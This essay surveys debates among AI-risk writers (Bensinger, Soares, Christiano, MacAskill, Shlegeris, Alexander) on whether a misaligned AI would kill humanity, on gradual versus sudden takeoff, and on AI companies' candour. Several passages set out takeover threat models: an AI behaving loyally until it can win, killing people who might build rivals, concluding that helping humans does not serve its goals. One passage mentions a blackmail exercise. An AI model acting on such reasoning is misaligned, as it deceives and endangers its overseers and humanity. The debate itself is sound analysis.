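If an AI is safe only because it is weak, that safety ends once it becomes capable enough to do harm. Anthropic says one limit of its own analysis is that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks from automated research. If AI takes over much of AI research, the limits on capability could disappear quickly. MacAskill's proposal that each AI help align the next would then depend on whether the AIs doing that work care about the result.

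### "Why would it bother to kill us?"

Failed alignment would not obviously kill everyone. Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's energy and matter, so an AI with no interest in people might mine asteroids instead. Or it might find people worth trading with.

Bensinger's brief reply to the Twitter user was that people are made of atoms an AI could use and are possible threats to it. His colleague Nate Soares gives a longer answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI could take resources from both asteroids and Earth rather than choosing between them. It would have a reason to consume living things as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. It could also kill everyone indirectly by enclosing the sun to capture its light, which would freeze Earth. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill the people who might build a rival superintelligence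 than to guard against one forever.

The trade objection usually appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party who is better at everything can still gain by concentrating on what it does best and trading with a weaker party for the rest. Bensinger and his colleagues reply in *The Problem* that the argument fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. After the car arrived, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of finding new work for them all. Soares adds that an AI would rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner if it could. He grants that some horses are still around because people like them, so much depends on whether an AI would like having people around.

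In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for leaving people alive would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Another commenter similarly argued that an AI would not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, because several superintelligent police for every living person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

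Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, and took MIRI's figure to be more like 99%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, since a few days' head start could decide who ends up with most of the resources. He also thought a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to secure control.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to people, and he confirmed that he had not thought much about other cases. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to satisfy that preference with an optimised replica, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He counts being replaced in this way as being killed.

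A commenter suggested that an AI could avoid this problem if it cared about people by respecting the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would leave living people alone and have no urge to create humans, so replicas would be of no use to it. The commenter thought that training on human culture might well produce this value. Someone else asked Soares why language models that seem to care about people were not evidence against his view. He replied that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is little evidence of whether the model cares. No experiment so far comes close to settling this, because nobody has observed an AI that could safely do without people.

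Another commenter estimated how deadly a takeover by a misaligned AI would be. They first gave a 50% chance that it kills more than 99% of people and, in that case, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. They later cut the 50% to 20%, which implies an 80% chance that at least about 80 million people survive a takeover. Bensinger, by contrast, expects a takeover to lead to extinction.

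One participant thought this mattered for honesty as well as accuracy. He or she argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading if the real odds are much lower. The participant compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge and said he would count any plausible future for humanity after such a takeover as death. Christiano thought Soares was overconfident, but also said the risk of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

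## How he addresses the public, and the disputes that followed

### His manner

Bensinger thinks softening the description of a catastrophe you expect is more dishonest than alarming people, so he talks explicitly about extinction. In 2026, he wrote that Anthropic ought to be telling the public that its technology "has a high chance of killing us all or otherwise devastating the world".

He usually quotes an opponent a sentence or two at a time and answers each in turn, as he did with the Twitter user's three-step story. This makes it easy to check whether he has dodged anything, but it can lead him to build too much on one badly worded sentence.

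He marks opinions as his own with phrases like "IMO" and "from my perspective". At the end of his reply to MacAskill, he thanks Max Harms and other MIRI colleagues for their help but says the reply "primarily reflects my own views". He also marks where a long paraphrase of a conversation with someone at MIRI starts and stops in that reply. He tells readers when he has shortened something for X, as he did with the three-step thread.

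He can also be sarcastic. In 2026 he parodied Anthropic's public messages as a string of cheerful announcements with smiling emoji, including "We're a normal company".

### A chart to replace two camps

Bensinger offered the chart in *AI Views Snapshots* as an alternative to sorting people into a "Rightthink Tribe" and a "Wrongthink Tribe". It had separate questions so that people could state specific claims and probabilities.

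A word like "doomer" combines a forecast with a policy view. Someone might put the chance of an AI takeover at 5% and still want governments to be able to halt AI development, while someone else might put it at 50% and think a halt is impossible. If both fill in a chart, you can see whether you disagree with each of them about the danger or about what to do.

Bensinger called the chart a conversation-starter and admitted that it omitted many important questions. Another user, Tetraspace, made a web version. The LessWrong copy has 61 comments in Bensinger's list of posts, while the EA Forum copy has none. MacAskill has put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, but he added that the figure depends on exactly how you define that risk.

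### How candid a company should be

Bensinger set out a standard for AI companies in his long 2026 reply. He asked whether Anthropic's average statement, "weighted by how visible Anthropic tries to make that statement", is enough to inform people who know nothing about the danger. By this standard, a message on the company's front page counts for much more than a warning deep in an essay.

Amodei, for example, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bensinger gives him little credit for this, because Amodei was answering a question on stage and Bensinger thinks hardly anyone outside the field knows what the phrase means. Anthropic has no large banner on its front page warning the public and asking people to write to Congress.

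Bensinger sets such a high standard because he regards building a product that endangers everyone as "an incredibly evil sort of thing to do by default". He thinks a company that does it anyway must, among many other things, raise the loudest alarm it can. Someone who compares Anthropic with an ordinary company, which warns people about its products only when the law requires it, could judge Anthropic much less harshly on the same facts. Bensinger says Anthropic could meet his standard and still believe it has a chance of aligning a superintelligence.

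Nobody in the dispute calculated such an average, and Bensinger relied on examples he picked himself. AI companies also publish a lot of product news, so one could fail this test even if everything it published about risk were frank. A fairer test would be what people learn from the statements about risk that they are likely to see. Bensinger's complaint about MacAskill in 2025 was roughly of this kind.

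### The exchange with MacAskill

MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X in September 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that MacAskill praised Yudkowsky and Soares for plainly stating what they believe but thought their arguments were poor, especially the parallels with evolution. He also thought they should have changed their views more in response to modern machine learning.

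His main objection was that the book skips the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects this to happen gradually, so people could first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align a slightly better one, and so on, without having to align a superintelligence directly. Each step would give them a great deal of AI labour and a better idea of what the first superintelligences would be like. He also argued that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, because an AI with the wrong goals might dislike risk and accept a deal with people rather than gamble on a takeover.

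MacAskill thought a worldwide ban was extremely unlikely and might backfire, since stopping the leading companies could let others catch up. He preferred many partial measures, including ways to slow the most dangerous period, and later called this an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He worried that the book's message would put people off these measures. He had once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but that person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was a big factor. The story shows that this confusion can deter potential donors, but it is only one conversation.

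#### Insufficient, not irrelevant

Bensinger wrote his reply for X because the review was there. He denied that MIRI considers present alignment work useless and, borrowing a distinction from Joe Collman, called it insufficient rather than irrelevant.

Bensinger used a story about a general to explain why gradual progress does not reassure him. In the story, a ruler says the general can never stage a coup because he receives only one new soldier a day. But the army will eventually be big enough, and every test of the general's loyalty will have taken place when a coup would have failed. Bensinger thinks AI is a harder case, since the AI will probably have changed by the time it can win. He also compared gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

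He also doubted that AI could do the alignment work. In his paraphrase of a MIRI colleague, the estimated progress that people and sub-superhuman AIs would make in a race is "basically none". Such an AI might be as stumped as the researchers or confidently wrong. An AI clever enough to do the work might also see that helping people did not serve its own goals. He did not trust dislike of risk to make an AI leave people in charge, because that is risky for the AI too, since people might build a bolder rival.

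Bensinger cited Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of gradual progress, as evidence that nobody should count on it. In 2018 Christiano put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30%. In 2022 he said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he later lost that bet.

Bensinger listed several assumptions that he thought MacAskill's optimism required, and argued that it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them were true. That leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that you would stop your family from boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

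MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He asked how anyone can be so sure, if the work is merely insufficient, that it will stay insufficient even with help from near-human AIs and extra time gained by controlling them or making deals with them. The general's story does not answer this, because it shows only that earlier tests might mislead people, not that they nearly always will. Bensinger's plane analogy supports stopping better than it supports the book's title, because it works even if the chance of ruin is 10%. But it works only if stopping is possible and does not create a comparable danger, and MacAskill doubted both.

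#### Who misread whom

MacAskill also said that Bensinger had got many of his views wrong.

| What Bensinger attributed to MacAskill | What MacAskill said he thinks |
|---|---|
| Governments should more or less sit back | He does not think this |
| Government monitoring of AI chips is a bad idea | He wants society to have more such options |
| AI doing AI research won't speed things up too much at first | He expects massive acceleration; his best guess is 3–5 years of progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of far more |
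| The builders of superintelligence will use its power well | He expects people to make a mess of the future even if alignment succeeds |
| The world should race to superintelligence | He wants to slow the most dangerous stage, though he leaned towards thinking faster progress now was mildly good |

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, was shocked by Bensinger's post and called its account of MacAskill a "ridiculous straw man". He asked how Bensinger had understood MacAskill's sentence calling the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger had hardly noticed it. He thought it might be a polite philosopher's way of describing a risk of one in ten thousand, partly because he still associated MacAskill with an older, more relaxed outlook. Shlegeris thought this was a common problem at MIRI. He argued that when someone says things will probably be fine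 because of some fact about the world, people there often mistake this for a plan that guarantees safety.

Bensinger apologised for misunderstanding MacAskill and added notes to the top of his post pointing readers to the corrections. He admitted he had been overconfident. He said he should have described the possible positions, explained the problem with each, and asked MacAskill which one he held, instead of making a best guess and attacking it.

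But Bensinger accepted only part of the blame. He accused MacAskill of "strawmanning MIRI a dozen different ways" and of being cagey about his own views. According to Shlegeris, MacAskill agreed with MIRI on much of what mattered most to it, including that companies were being reckless and that governments might need the power to slow AI. Bensinger thought few of the hundred thousand people who saw the review would have guessed this. He wrote that he would have felt dramatically better about the review if MacAskill had added one sentence about the value of being able to slow AI down.

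There is decent evidence for part of this complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also thought MacAskill was wrong to say the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. Mowshowitz had praised the book highly, so he was not a neutral judge, but the book's main story supports his point, since the AI in it stalls at around human level and still wins. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Bensinger that he was reading too much into one paragraph, but agreed that MacAskill had mischaracterised the book's policies. MacAskill conceded that he had worded his sentence on regulation badly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review did not sound alarmed enough.

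Shlegeris defended MacAskill's decision to focus on the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had made that claim central to their book, so a reviewer could reasonably answer it instead of weaker claims he agreed with. Shlegeris also called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, though he would tell people to skip the third part, on policy.

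### Anthropic and Open Philanthropy

The second dispute began on X, probably in or shortly before the second week of April 2026. Someone asked Bensinger what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk, and he accused "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of holding strange and perverse views. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder with close ties to effective altruism.

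He attributed three views to this group. They expected vastly superhuman AI soon but refused to worry about dangers nobody could yet observe. They demanded proof from anyone who thought alignment was intractable or that governments could cooperate, and both demands favoured carrying on. They also wanted worried people to play down their concerns now to have more influence later. Bensinger argued that ordinary scientists would have been more likely to say what they thought. He added that governments are "incredibly trigger-happy about banning things".

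The "Scott" in Bensinger's long reply is Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander said the accusation was untrue. He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, had published a 50% estimate of doom and called the situation terrifying. He also accused MIRI of helping to start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI.

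His larger complaint was about strategy. He thought every plan for surviving AI looked unlikely to work, so he wanted people to pursue many at once. He supported a pause in theory, but thought MIRI and a few others were sabotaging everyone else's plans in order to force people into theirs. He argued that without safety-minded people at the leading companies, the race would be between firms that cared even less about safety.

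#### Did he describe them correctly?

Shlegeris thought both men were confused. He found Bensinger's first two points a fairly reasonable account of Anthropic's leaders, but not of the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. They had spent years trying to think through the dangers of superintelligence in detail. He said Bensinger should be ashamed of the post and advised readers to put very little trust in his claims about other people's beliefs.

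Habryka replied that Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. He thought Bensinger's description was something of a straw man, but that it fitted Anthropic's leaders and, at his best guess, the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre's head, Zach Robinson, also sits on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. When the MIRI book came out, Robinson had posted a thread urging people to accept uncertainty and leave room for AI's benefits. thezvi treated the thread as an example of people attacking a message because it might damage the movement's respectability.

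The groups overlap. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character there. Habryka estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent was at Anthropic, though another commenter doubted it was more than half. But people who work at Anthropic don't necessarily share its leader's opinions. Carlsmith showed his post about the move to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and said he was speaking only for himself.

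Bensinger apologised for sounding as if he were criticising everyone at Open Philanthropy and accepted that many of its staff had reasonable views. He also admitted that he had confused matters by mixing present opinions with old habits and by sarcastically putting his criticisms into his summaries of other people's views. The sarcastic summaries were an odd choice for him, because in 2022 he had published a LessWrong post whose title included "ITT-passing and civility are good". A person passes the ITT, or ideological Turing test, by describing a view so well that its holders would take them for one of their own.

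#### What he still claimed

Bensinger maintained that Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI was a disaster, and that people in and around the funder had contributed to a culture of caginess that damaged public discussion of AI risk. He accused Anthropic of lying to the public about whether its safety policy was binding, and to investors about not accelerating AI progress. He conceded that his line about bans was too glib, since an international ban on superintelligence would be hard to achieve. But he said it was a myth that MIRI had started the race.

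Open Philanthropy's staff had a reason for working quietly. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser had earlier credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His possible examples included government AI safety institutes, chip export controls and companies' own safety policies. He thought public argument might be necessary but was far from sufficient. If Bensinger is right that Anthropic abandoned its main commitments when they became inconvenient, the companies' policies are the weakest of these examples because, unlike export controls, they depend on a company keeping its word.

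Amodei's writing is more alarmed than Bensinger's parody suggests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it would be "absurd to shrug" at the risks and described the essay as an attempt "to jolt people awake". He has also said he wishes AGI were five to ten years away. He thinks foreign rivals make an enforceable slowdown very hard, but that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could work something out if the United States stopped selling chips to China. Anthropic's blackmail exercise had a similar purpose to the essay. In a remark posted by Willison (2026), a member of the company's alignment team explains that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "visceral" results.

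Bensinger answered that Amodei opens the same essay by misrepresenting MIRI's position without naming MIRI. Amodei warned that pessimism about alignment could be self-fulfilling, and Bensinger thought this was truer of Amodei's own pessimism about cooperation with China. He also quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Amodei had wrongly implied that Anthropic had the technical problem under control. Greenblatt also thought people skimming the essay might miss that most of humanity could die.

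Whether Amodei is being evasive depends partly on what he believes. Shlegeris thinks he sincerely puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, which Shlegeris considers indefensible. Alexander thinks Amodei is more worried about permanent dictatorship. If they are right, some of his calm about AI takeover is an honest mistake, and the remedy is to argue with him about alignment. But Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks". Amodei expects powerful AI within years, so that wording is misleading however small he thinks the risk is.

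The charge of sabotage held up less well. Bensinger asked how his posts could stop anyone at Anthropic from doing research. Shlegeris, who had criticised Bensinger more harshly than Alexander had, denied that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists and said it used very little of its support to attack other safety advocates. Alexander accepted this, apologised to MIRI, and narrowed his complaint to Bensinger, the campaign group PauseAI and perhaps Yudkowsky.
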